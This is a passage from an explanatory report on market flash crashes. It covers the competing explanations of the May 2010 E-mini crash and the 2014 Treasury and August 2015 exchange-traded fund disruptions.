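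In those five seconds, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers arrived. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied, then began to climb. By 3:08 the E-mini had risen 6.4% from its low, more than reversing its 5.1% loss since 2:32.

The mutual fund company's program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by about 2:51, at well over twice its average pace during the fall. Fundamental sellers as a whole also sold more during the recovery than during the fall. The price rose anyway because fundamental buyers more than doubled their net purchases.

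The staff gave the pause some of the credit for the recovery because it let traders reconsider and programs reset. The timing supports this view, but low prices were also a reason to buy, so the timing doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the pause.

### The second crisis, in individual shares

Many individual shares had not yet reached their lowest prices when the E-mini began to recover. Those lows came at about 2:48 or 2:49, according to *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*.

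Many of the firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had built safety pauses into their programs. If prices moved beyond a set threshold, the program stopped trading until a person reviewed the situation. The fall in the E-mini and SPY crossed many firms' thresholds at about 2:45, so they left the market at the same time.

These firms told the staff that they first had to work out whether the prices were real or the result of faulty data. They checked their losses, their position limits and whether their systems could handle the volume. They also worried that the exchanges would cancel some trades. If a firm bought shares at a very low price and resold them a moment later at a profit, and the exchange then cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have sold shares it did not own. So many kinds of securities were falling at once that some feared there had been a catastrophe they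 had not yet heard about.

Some firms came back with wider spreads or smaller orders, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand, but because volume had risen nearly tenfold, they could keep up with only some of their usual securities.

The staff did not attribute these withdrawals to defects. The pauses worked as their owners intended, and a firm that did not know whether its data were correct had good reason to stop. The staff noted that one firm's withdrawal may hardly matter, but a liquidity crisis can develop when many leave at once. This is a fairly pure interaction effect, whatever started the fall in the E-mini. A better program at one firm would have done little to help, and the most obvious improvement, a more sensitive safety pause, would have taken that firm out of the market sooner.

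Share trading also had no equivalent of the E-mini's single pause, because the same share traded on many exchanges and other venues under different rules. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share, orders could go elsewhere and trade immediately. According to the preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC staffs, some people thought the slowdowns drained buyers from the market, while others thought they gave new buyers time to arrive. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds. The rules allowed this when another exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond. The staffs were still investigating whether bypassing Arca had thinned trading in those funds when they wrote the report.

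Meanwhile, many of the dealers who usually fill a large share of small investors' orders themselves began sending most or all of those orders to the exchanges. There the orders competed with everyone else's for the few remaining bids. Many were stop orders that the fall in prices had just triggered.

In some shares, the only price available was a *stub quote*, a placeholder that nobody expected to be used. Market makers on the stock exchanges had to offer both to buy and to sell at all times, and those that did not want to trade could meet this duty with quotes such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. Suppose a share is trading at $40 and the order book contains a bid for 200 shares at $39.90 and, below that, only a stub quote at $0.01. A market order to sell 300 shares gets $39.90 each for the first 200 and one cent each for the other 100. On 6 May, shares traded for as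 little as one cent and as much as $100,000.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, about 2 billion shares changed hands, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. About 86% of securities fell by less than 10% from that price. But more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. Exchange-traded funds made up about 70% of the securities that fell far enough for the exchanges to cancel trades.

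By about 3:00 most securities were back at reasonable prices. The Dow, which had been down by nearly 1,000 points, closed 348 points lower. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the body through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself, agreed to cancel trades that were 60% or more away from the earlier price, so an investor whose stop order had sold at half the earlier price got no relief. Many firms complained to the staff about where the exchanges had set the cutoff and how opaque the process had been. Uncertainty about cancellations had made some of these firms less willing to trade during the crash.

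The existing market-wide circuit breakers were never triggered. In June the SEC approved a trial of breakers for individual shares, starting with those in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would pause across the country for five minutes. Regulators later replaced these pauses with price bands, which block trades outside a set range.

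## Competing explanations of the 2010 Flash Crash

The official staff report on the crash described both a badly designed sale and many firms leaving the market at once, and readers drew different lessons from it. In the trade press, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* led with the seller. The day after the report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Researchers and prosecutors have since added a breakdown of arbitrage, deceptive orders from a trader in London, and late price reports. Some of these explanations concern what triggered the crash and others what amplified it, so more than one can be right.

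### A careless seller

The mutual fund company had sold more carefully before, once taking more than five hours to sell as many contracts as it sold in about 20 minutes on 6 May. The 6 May sale was more unusual for its speed than for its size. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimate that orders this large reach the US market several times a year. They think such orders rarely cause crashes because traders normally execute them more slowly.

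The timing and pace of the program's selling count against blaming it alone for the crash. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the E-mini reached its low, and it sold the other 40,000 faster, while the price was rising. If its selling had been enough to push the price down 5%, one would expect the faster selling to push it down further.

It is also unclear how aggressively the program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately and only waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, had the seller's own trading records. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, a 2016 version of that paper reported that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

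Kyle and Obizhaeva also estimated how far a sale of this size should move the price. Their benchmark is a stock that trades $40 million a day and whose price typically moves by 2% a day. From about 400,000 orders in US stocks between 2001 and 2005, they worked out that selling 1% of a day's volume lowers such a stock's price by about 0.05%. For any other market, their formula is roughly

fall = 0.05% × ∛(*v* / $40 million) × (*σ* / 2%)^(4/3) × *q*,

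where *v* is daily trading in dollars, *σ* is the typical daily price move, and *q* is the sale as a percentage of a day's volume. The cube root means that selling a given share of a day's volume moves a busy market more than a quiet one. Kyle and Obizhaeva's reasoning is that a busy market gets through its trading faster. By their reckoning, a day in index futures is like 225 days in a less active stock, so selling 5% of one day's volume in the futures is like selling 5% of the stock's volume every day for 225 days.

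In the month before the crash, trading in the E-mini and in shares came to about $293 billion a day. Adjusted for inflation, that is about 6,600 times $40 million, and the cube root of that ratio is 18.8. A typical daily move of 1.07% gives a factor of 0.434. The sale was 1.49% of a day's volume, so the predicted fall is 0.05% × 18.8 × 0.434 × 1.49, or about 0.61%. The E-mini actually fell 5.12%, more than eight times the prediction.

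The predicted fall is larger if traders had come to expect daily moves of 2%, or if the E-mini was cut off from buyers in the share market. The last column below gives the feedback gain *g* that would turn each predicted fall *d* into the actual fall *T*, using the formula *T* = *d* / (1 − *g*).

| Assumptions | Predicted fall | Gain needed to reach 5.12% |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini and shares are one market, recent volatility | 0.44–0.73% | 0.86–0.91 |
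| E-mini and shares are one market, 2% volatility | 1.39–1.65% | 0.68–0.73 |
| E-mini alone, recent volatility | 0.76–1.29% | 0.75–0.85 |
| E-mini alone, 2% volatility | 2.35–2.91% | 0.43–0.54 |

These gains are rough estimates. The program had sold less than half of its contracts by the low, which would make the first fall smaller and the gain higher. Other investors were also selling heavily, which has the opposite effect. But even the highest prediction leaves more than two-fifths of the fall unexplained.

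Kyle and Obizhaeva suspect that prices fell further than the formula predicted because the program sold so quickly. They fitted the formula to orders that traders had executed at a prudent pace, and the program sold about 15 times faster than two earlier orders of similar size. In a related model they developed, the temporary part of a price fall is proportional to the speed of selling. Multiplying the predicted fall of 0.61% by 15 gives more than 9%, well above the actual fall. Speed could therefore explain the whole gap, but the calculation is too crude to show that it did.

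The related model could also explain why the price rose while the program was still selling. In the model, traders take very fast selling as a sign that bad news is coming, and when none comes, the price recovers even if the selling continues. If this is right, much of the damage from the careless instruction came from how other traders interpreted the selling.

### High-frequency traders who behaved as usual

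The public mainly suspected computerized trading. In a June 2010 survey cited in the 2014 version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper, over 80% of US advisers to small investors named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary contributor to the day's volatility.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any moment. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200, as market makers. They sorted these accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so a firm that behaved differently on 6 May stayed in its group.

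The researchers then compared each group's purchases and sales, second by second, with price changes in the same second and the previous 20 seconds. On the first three days, high-frequency traders tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. The traditional market makers did the reverse, buying from people in a hurry to sell. The market makers' pattern changed as prices fell on 6 May, but the researchers found no clear change in the high-frequency traders' pattern. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net during the four days, a small fraction of the 75,000 for sale.

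The unchanged pattern in these firms' trading is a good reason to think that the crash was partly an interaction effect. A defect would probably have disrupted the relationship between prices and the firms' trades, but they seem to have followed their usual rules in a market with far fewer buyers. If traders respond to a fall as they always do, but each trade moves the price ten times as far, the feedback gain from their trading rises tenfold, for example from 0.05 on a quiet day to 0.5.

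High-frequency traders could have worsened the fall even while behaving as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues looked at the last 100 contracts traded at the best bid before it dropped. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders did 55% of the selling that used up those final bids, compared with 34% of all selling to waiting buyers. At the new, lower bid, their share fell to 15%. They were good at anticipating when the bid was about to drop, and they sold to the last buyers at that price before slower traders could. They did much the same on 6 May, when their sales also seemed to move prices more, and for longer.

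This habit makes a price change happen a moment sooner in a calm market, but in a one-sided market it takes away buyers whom other sellers need. The 2014 version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". These traders sold most of their holdings while the price was falling, whereas the traditional market makers kept what they had bought until after the five-second pause.

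The fall lasted only about 13 minutes, so a moderate change in traders' behaviour could have gone undetected, and results for a group can hide differences between its 16 accounts. The records leave out orders that never traded, so they do not show how many buy orders each group cancelled, although the disappearance of those orders was central to the crash.

### Arbitrage that stopped connecting the markets

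Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in the E-mini with buyers of SPY and the underlying shares. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, explains that when arbitrage fails, the seller can sell only to buyers in the E-mini. Kyle and Obizhaeva's figures suggest how much this could matter, since treating the E-mini as a separate market raises the predicted fall by about three-quarters.

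Menkveld and Yueshen looked for signs of weak arbitrage in the gaps between prices for the same asset on different exchanges. They used a standard statistical alarm that goes off when the gaps become abnormally wide. The alarm went off before prices plunged in the E-mini, SPY, and the 31 S&P 500 shares that crashed hardest. For the manufacturer 3M, quotes on the BATS exchange drifted away from those on other exchanges just before the plunge. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen adds that the first shares to show a breakdown were also the first to crash.

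At the worst point, someone could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. The mutual fund company sold most of its contracts after arbitrage had broken down. Yueshen, who calls the seller "a victim of the crash", estimates that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2–6% of the order's value.

Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as "suggestive", and the breakdown in arbitrage they identify between the E-mini and SPY came too late to have started the crash. They date it to about 2:44:27, when the E-mini had already fallen about 3% since 2:41. The breakdown may have deepened the last minute of the fall, including the 1.7% drop in 15 seconds. The wide price gaps could also be a symptom of the crash, since prices that move violently tend to drift apart even when arbitrageurs are active.

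The reason for the breakdown is uncertain too. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin measured how quickly orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange reacted to price changes in the E-mini. Until the five-second pause, the reaction came within about 8 milliseconds, roughly twice the time light needs to travel between the two exchanges. SPY orders were therefore still reacting to the E-mini a minute after the prices had diverged. The reaction disappeared after the pause and did not return until about 2:55.

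Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs reached their position limits. In a normal market, prices move both ways, so an arbitrageur who buys the E-mini and sells SPY can soon reverse the trade. During a long one-way fall, these positions accumulate until they reach the limits agreed with the firms that guarantee the trades. If this conjecture is right, the breakdown was another interaction effect. Each limit protects one firm from ruin, but many firms would have reached their limits together, leaving nobody to close the gap between E-mini and SPY prices.

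Splitting trading across venues probably also worsened the crash for individual shares and funds. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, measured how widely trading was split and found that this helped explain the most extreme price moves.

### Navinder Sarao's deceptive orders

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' home. US prosecutors accused him of *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel. His program placed large sell orders, usually about a tenth of a percent above the best ask, where they were unlikely to trade. Most often it placed 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh lowest asking prices, 2,400 in all.

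The CFTC alleged that on 6 May these orders were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million. For a time they made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the book and nearly equalled all the buy orders combined. On this theory, other traders' programs treated the imbalance as a sign that prices were about to fall and lowered their own prices.

The Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* records that Sarao was indicted on 22 counts in September 2015 and pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He agreed to give up $12.9 million in illegal profits, and the CFTC sought more than $38 million and a permanent trading ban, according to Fortune (2016). The original charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In January 2020 the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London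 jail, and prosecutors asked for no more prison time because he had helped them catch other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he broke the law, but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues tested the causal claim using millisecond data on the E-mini's order book from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. They examined whether an excess of sell orders at each price level predicted the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 sell contracts at the fourth to seventh levels was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The E-mini fell about 500 basis points during the crash. Even if the effect repeated every five seconds for an hour, it would add up to less than 10 basis points. When they left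 out 6 May, the day of the crash, the effect shrank further and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Terrence Hendershott, an expert for the government, had found that such imbalances did affect prices. When Aldrich and colleagues ran the analysis most like his, they found an effect similar in direction and size but could not distinguish it from chance. They also point out that the government accused Sarao of manipulating prices on at least twelve days, only one of which had a crash.

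Most of those 34 days were ordinary, though, and an imbalance that hardly matters in a deep market might matter more when buyers are already leaving. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs may have been watching orders far from the best price, and that these imbalances could have helped drive other traders away. Nobody can rule that out afterwards, but many other actions could have had the same effect in a market that fragile, and Sarao could hardly have foreseen it. Foreseeability mattered in court because US sentencing guidelines for fraud count only losses the offender could reasonably have foreseen.

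### Whether the official account is enough

Aldrich and colleagues think the staff report's explanation, a nervous market and a very large, badly executed sale, is enough to account for the crash without Sarao. They compare the day with 9 August 2011, when the E-mini market was under similar stress and its exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices that afternoon followed a very similar path, except that there was no crash, so a nervous, busy market was not enough by itself to cause one.

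They also built a simulated market with two high-frequency traders and a third trader who stands for everyone else and buys, sells and places orders at random. When the price has dropped by at least two of the smallest possible steps, a high-frequency trader sells to every buyer at the best bid and then offers to trade one step lower. Each run covers about 17 minutes and counts as a crash if the price moves more than 5% in either direction within a minute. In a second version, the third trader leans towards selling, to represent the mutual fund company's order. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that ended in a crash.

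| Chance that the next action comes from everyone else | Crashes without the large sale | Crashes with the large sale |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

In these runs, the large sale adds between 2 and 15 percentage points to the crash rate. Reducing everyone else's share of the activity from 80% to 60% adds at least 45 points. This fits the view that the sale was dangerous mainly because other investors were leaving.

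The simulation shows that such a crash is possible but does not establish that the Flash Crash happened this way. Aldrich and colleagues gave their high-frequency traders a price-chasing rule, which they acknowledge does not accurately describe real firms. The simulated sale also puts constant pressure on the market and does not speed up when volume rises, so the simulation does not test the loop between volume and selling that critics of the staff report wanted to see demonstrated.

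### Late price reports

While studying the order data, Aldrich and colleagues found a reporting delay that could change the explanation of the crash. Traders can follow a combined feed, the consolidated tape, that lists share trades from all the exchanges. It also lists off-exchange trades, which made up 18% of the volume in SPY that day. At 2:42:45, some of the off-exchange reports began to arrive late. Because the tape mixed old prices with current ones, SPY appeared to jump rapidly between its true price and a higher one that was no longer available.

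The rules at the time allowed firms 90 seconds to report such trades without marking them as late. The delay grew steadily to 90 seconds at 2:46:18, and from then on the stale prices were marked as late. To see how unusual this was, Aldrich and colleagues counted the quarter-second intervals in which SPY's highest and lowest reported prices were more than 50 cents apart. They found 878 on 6 May, all after the delays began. Of the other 33 days in their sample, six had one each and the rest had none.

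Programs that noticed the contradictory prices may have stopped trading because they could not tell which were real. Many firms told the official investigators that they had paused to check their data. Faulty data would then be part of the cause of the crash, although the firms that reported late seem to have broken no rule. Alternatively, the delays may have been a symptom of the crash, with trading so heavy that some firms fell behind with their reports.

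The data might also mean that the exchange's five-second pause deserves less credit for stopping the fall. Aldrich and colleagues read the data as showing that prices kept falling after the pause and began to rise only about 15 seconds later, when the late reports also stopped for about five seconds. They suggest that the pause may have helped indirectly by giving the firms time to catch up.

The order of events makes me doubt the larger claim.

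The steep part of the fall had begun by about 2:42, before the first late report, so the delays could have worsened the crash but not started it. The warning labels appeared almost half a minute after prices had begun to recover, so they cannot have started the recovery either. The data feeds the programs relied on are also unknown, and a firm that ignored the consolidated tape would not have noticed the delays. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary. Regulators cut the time allowed for reporting to 30 seconds in November 2010 and to 10 seconds three years later.

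### A disputed warning signal

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, argued that the danger was measurable in advance. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, and such people tend to trade in one direction. A long run of one-sided trading may therefore drive market makers out. The measure, known as VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume, estimates how much of each block came from eager buyers (*B*) and eager sellers (*S*), and averages

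|*B* − *S*| / (*B* + *S*)

over a run of recent blocks. A block of 40,000 contracts with 24,000 from buyers and 16,000 from sellers scores 0.2. Easley and colleagues found abnormal levels in the hours before the crash.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, disagreed with Easley and colleagues, finding that VPIN peaked after the crash rather than before it and predicted volatility poorly. Most of its limited predictive power came from its mechanical link with the pace of trading, which anyone can observe directly. Part of the problem is that Easley and colleagues inferred buy and sell volume from price changes, so a large price move by itself makes trading look one-sided.

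Even a reliable warning would not show whether a careless sale or an interaction effect caused a crash, because both produce one-sided trading. If many market makers relied on the same warning, they might all withdraw at once and cause the crash it predicts.

### What the three questions show

No one has found a program that behaved in a way its owner did not intend. The mutual fund company's program sold at the rate it was set to, the safety pauses worked, and Sarao's program deceived people, as it was designed to. The late price reports come closest to a malfunction, but it is unclear whether they affected anyone's trading.

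The fall probably would not have happened that afternoon without the careless instruction. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year, and similar stress in August 2011 did not lead to a crash. But the sale alone would probably have caused a much smaller fall.

The mutual fund company surely would have wanted a different program, since it had used a more careful method before and the hasty one may have cost it over $100 million. The high-frequency traders, market makers and arbitrageurs had little reason to change rules that limited their own losses. Sarao would also have kept his program, at least until he faced prosecution.

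A poor instruction probably triggered the crash, with interaction effects as the main amplifier. A price limit on one order would probably have prevented this crash, but it would have left the market just as fragile. There is good evidence of the size and speed of the sale, the small amount that high-frequency traders were willing to hold, and the price gaps between markets. How much of the 5% fall each caused is still a matter of judgement, because so much went wrong within the same five minutes and nobody can rerun the afternoon with one cause removed. The programs remain secret, and Kirilenko and colleagues write that the CFTC shut off academic access to the relevant trading data after they published their first results.

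## Treasury bonds in 2014, exchange-traded funds in 2015 and sterling in 2016

US government bonds in 2014, American exchange-traded funds in 2015 and the British pound in 2016 all moved sharply and then reversed much of the move within minutes. Investigators had identified one large, hasty sale in the 2010 crash, but they found nothing comparable behind these three events. Each time, officials described a fragile market but named no firm whose mistake had started the move.

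| Event | Size of the move | Time to the extreme | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year US Treasury notes, 15 October 2014 | Yield fell 0.16 percentage points | 6 minutes | Most of it within 5 minutes |
| SPY fund, 24 August 2015 | Opened 5.2% down, then fell to 7.8% down | 5 minutes | Above its opening price by 9:40 |
| Sterling against the dollar, 7 October 2016 | Fell about 9% | About 40 seconds | Most of it within 10 minutes |

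The middle row understates what happened in 2015, because some other funds fell much further than SPY.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

The US government borrows by selling bonds called Treasuries. A bond's *yield* is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so the yield falls when the price rises. The event of 15 October 2014 was a flash crash in reverse. Buyers chased the price up, which creates the same feedback as sellers chasing it down.

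The main account is the *Joint Staff Report* (2015), by staff of the U.S. Department of the Treasury, the SEC, the CFTC, the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The day's only notable news came at 8:30 a.m., when data showed that retail sales excluding cars had fallen 0.2% in September. Economists had expected a 0.2% rise. From the previous two years' data, the staff calculated that a surprise of this size should lower the ten-year yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but the yield fell 0.11 points in 25 minutes. Many funds trading with borrowed money had bet on higher interest rates and were buying Treasuries to close those bets, which may explain part of the initial fall.

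It does not explain the swing in the yield an hour later. Just after 9:33 the yield began to fall from 2.02%, reaching 1.86% in a little over six minutes. Five minutes after that it was back at 1.99%. No news accompanied either move. The price of a ten-year note rises by roughly 9% for each percentage point the yield falls, so the drop in yield raised the price by about 1.4%. That is small next to the 5% fall of 2010, but large for the deepest government bond market in the world. Over the whole day the yield had a range of 0.37 percentage points. Only three days since 1998 had seen a wider range, and each brought a major policy announcement.

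Market depth had been shrinking since the retail sales figures came out. Between 9:30 and 9:45, the orders waiting in the ten-year note were about a fifth of their average for the year, while trading volume was six to ten times its usual level. The 2010 crash also combined heavy trading with very few waiting orders, but trading never broke down in 2014 as it had then. Prices moved without gaps, and the platforms did not cancel any trades.

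Most of the trading came from *principal trading firms*, which trade their own money almost entirely by program. The group includes high-frequency traders, though the staff avoided that term because it is hard to define clearly. As the price rose, these firms did 73.5% of the trading in ten-year notes and 68.4% in the matching futures. The banks that traditionally make markets in Treasuries did 21.4% and 14.1%.

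Both groups protected themselves in different ways. The trading firms kept their spreads narrow but offered much smaller quantities. The banks widened their spreads and for brief periods had few or no sell orders in the market for the notes. Each response was sensible for the firm that made it, but together they left buyers with very little to buy.

The trading firms' combined holdings hardly changed during those twelve minutes because two kinds of program roughly cancelled each other out. Some supplied sell orders while others, just as important by volume, chased the rising price. The total could also have been flat if all the firms had been making markets, so the staff examined individual programs. A market maker that has sold a lot in a rising market will often buy some back to limit its risk, but most of the firms' eager buying during the rise enlarged positions the programs already held.

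### What the Treasury inquiry ruled out

The staff had records of orders and trades on the main electronic platforms that identified the firms behind them, and compared the day with 16 others. They found no exceptionally large trade of the kind a typing error or a firm in distress might produce. Near the start of the move, someone bought 3,000 ten-year futures contracts in one order, and a purchase of 2,100 followed 22 seconds later. Orders of that size were common on other days, and neither moved the price much. But new sell orders did not fully replace those the two purchases had filled, so the purchases probably helped to thin the market. Stop orders played almost no part in the move.

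At about 9:34, a few firms that barely traded that day cancelled a very large number of orders far from the current price. The burst of messages slowed the futures exchange's computer, and some trading programs change their behaviour when they detect such delays. A defect could cause such a burst, but the staff did not establish why the firms cancelled the orders or whether the cancellations affected prices.

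The other oddity is that the price of the 30-year contract turned at about 9:39, just as some large sell orders became visible. Traders in Treasury futures can see only the ten best prices on each side of the order book, and these orders had been waiting at higher prices, out of view, until the price rose. Most of them never traded. Programs that compare visible buy and sell orders may have reacted to them, which is how prosecutors thought Navinder Sarao's orders worked in 2010. The staff did not suggest that the 2014 orders were deceptive.

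The closest thing to a fault was *self-trading*, in which one firm is both buyer and seller. The table shows self-trading as a share of all trading in the ten-year note and its futures contract.

| Period | Notes | Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days in April 2014 | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| 15 October, whole day | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 15 October, 9:33–9:39, price rising | 14.9% | 11.5% |
| 15 October, 9:39–9:45, price falling | 1.2% | 4.8% |

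Self-trading can be illegal if the firm intends to mislead others, and the staff made no finding on intent. It can also happen innocently. A firm may run one program that posts sell orders and another that buys when it expects the price to rise, and the second may happen to buy from the first. The firm's holdings don't change, but other traders see an eager buyer and one fewer sell order.

During the price rise, self-trades accounted for almost a fifth of the excess of buyer-initiated over seller-initiated trading in the ten-year note, and about a third in the five-year note. Exchanges offered a setting that blocks self-trades, so firms could easily have prevented them. But removing every self-trade would have left about four-fifths of the imbalance in the ten-year note, and the staff could not say whether self-trading had moved prices at all.

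A better program at any one firm would therefore probably not have prevented the event. In an appendix on the risks of automation, the U.S. Department of the Treasury and the other agencies treat malfunctioning programs separately from sudden losses of liquidity, which they think can happen "even when a firm executes its strategy perfectly". The futures exchange responded in December 2014 by setting new limits on how far the prices of some interest-rate contracts could move. The platforms for trading the notes themselves still had no circuit breaker when the inquiry ended.

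### Price bands and the opening of 24 August 2015

Share markets had much stronger protection by then. The trading pauses that US regulators introduced soon after the 2010 crash began only after a share had traded at a bad price. In 2013 exchanges began to replace them with *limit up-limit down*, a system of moving price bands that blocks trades at such prices.

Each share has a reference price, normally the average of its trades over the previous five minutes, and it may not trade more than a set percentage above or below that price. In 2015 the limit for most shares and funds was 5% or 10%, depending on how large and heavily traded they were. The limit doubled during the first 15 minutes of the day, so a large company's share with a 5% limit and a reference price of $50 could trade between $45 and $55 at 9:40 a.m. If sellers push the lowest ask down to the lower limit and it stays there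 for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops on every venue for five minutes. The exchange that lists the share then reopens it with an auction.

Share prices had been falling in the US and abroad before Monday 24 August 2015, as SEC chair Mary Jo White recalled in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. The SEC published a research note about that Monday in December, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its summary. Before the stock market opened, the E-mini future fell 5%, the most its exchange allowed, and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. Traders lost their best guide to share prices just as they were deciding what to pay at the opening.

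Many stocks then opened late. The New York Stock Exchange relied partly on people to open its listed stocks on volatile days. It had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45. Other venues traded the stocks in the meantime, but without the large opening auction that normally sets a dependable price.

Heavy selling met very few buyers. In the first minutes, trading in the 41 largest companies was more than 400% above normal, while market depth, the orders waiting within 19 cents of the best price, was down by more than 70%. Depth was down by more than 90% for exchange-traded products, which are mostly exchange-traded funds. Shares in over a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below Friday's close in the first 15 minutes.

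The bands did little to stop this. Six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20% soon after opening, yet only one triggered a pause. One likely reason is that the bands start from the opening price rather than the previous close. A share that opens 12% down can lose a further 10% without passing the limit, which leaves it about 21% below Friday's close.

A different safeguard, which pauses the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, failed because of stale data. The company that calculates the index generally used prices only from the exchange where each share was listed, so a share that had not yet opened in New York still counted at Friday's price. If half of an index by value has fallen 8% and the other half is still counted at old prices, the index appears to be down only 4%. The published S&P 500 never fell more than 5.2% that morning, but the SEC's staff, using live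 prices from all venues, put the fall in the value of SPY's holdings at 8%.

With up-to-date prices, the pause would probably have taken effect and given the exchange time to open trading in its remaining shares, though nobody can tell how much calmer the market would have been. The index calculation followed its usual method, and no trading program had malfunctioned. The method was reasonable for publishing an index on a normal morning but a poor basis for an emergency rule.

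### Funds that fell below the value of their holdings

The worst disorder was in exchange-traded funds. When a fund is cheap relative to its assets, arbitrageurs buy the fund and sell the assets short. They can normally exchange the fund's shares for the assets with the company that issued them, then use the assets to settle the short sale. But they need to know what the assets are worth and be able to sell them.

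Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of ten shares, and three of them have paused or not yet opened. Each of the three might reopen at its last price or as much as 20% lower. They make up 30% of the fund, so the fund could be worth anything from its value at last prices to 6% less. An arbitrageur who has to act now will bid near the bottom of that range, and lower still if unable to sell those three shares as a hedge.

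Selling the other seven was also harder than usual. More than 2,000 securities fell far enough that morning to trigger a rule that allowed short sales only above the best bid. An arbitrageur therefore could not sell short to existing bidders and had to wait for someone to pay more.

The pauses were unevenly spread. Of the 1,278 that day, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Those products averaged more than three pauses each, while about 80% of exchange-traded products had none. *ETFs* (2016), by the fund company WisdomTree, points out that pauses were also common as prices recovered. About 60% of all pauses came while prices were rising from their lows, according to Nadig's *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (2015).

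The bands could slow a recovery. Suppose a fund worth $90 has fallen to $60, and the band is 10%. Buyers can lift the price to $66 before trading pauses at the upper limit. If trading reopens at the limit each time, the next limits are $72.60, $79.86 and $87.85. The fund needs four five-minute pauses, or 20 minutes without trading, to get back to $90. A reopening auction with plenty of buyers could shorten this by setting a higher price, but buyers were scarce on 24 August.

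But trading pauses in the underlying shares cannot be the whole explanation. The iShares Core S&P 500 fund follows the same index as SPY, yet it was down about 26% at its low, compared with 7.8% for SPY. Anyone watching SPY knew roughly what the iShares fund was worth, however many of the underlying shares had paused.

Other things must have kept buyers away from particular funds. In a letter to the SEC, Reginald Browne, who ran a brokerage's trading in exchange-traded funds, blamed thin market making and the kinds of sell orders investors used, as well as the trading rules (Browne (2015)). The SEC's figures support part of this. Its staff inferred that much of the selling after the opening came from orders placed with little regard to Friday's prices. Market orders and triggered stop orders both fit that description. An investor whose stop order sold a fund at 26% below Friday's close had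 given a poor instruction, and could have avoided the loss by setting a minimum price. But thousands of investors had done the same, so no single investor could have prevented the crash.

With a better program, one that valued the iShares fund from the price of SPY, a market maker with the capital and nerve to keep buying could have made a large profit that morning while supporting the price. The rules for cancelling trades made this riskier, because an exchange might cancel the cheap purchase but not the hedge, as firms had feared in 2010. The New York Stock Exchange's *Strengthening U.S. equity* later proposed aligning the cancellation rules with the price bands.

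### The failed fund-pricing system, and the rules since

One defect did affect funds that week. SunGard, a software company, ran an accounting system that the bank BNY Mellon used to value funds for its clients. The system broke down after an update on Saturday 22 August, and for several days the bank struggled to produce end-of-day values for hundreds of mutual funds and exchange-traded funds.

This failure does not explain Monday's disorder, because the funds had crashed and mostly recovered by mid-morning, and the missing values were not due until after the market closed at 4 p.m. During the day, market makers price funds from the live prices of their holdings and of related futures. The failure could have made a nervous week worse, and it delayed or distorted the prices at which people bought and sold mutual funds. The summary of the SEC's note does not mention it among that morning's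 issues.

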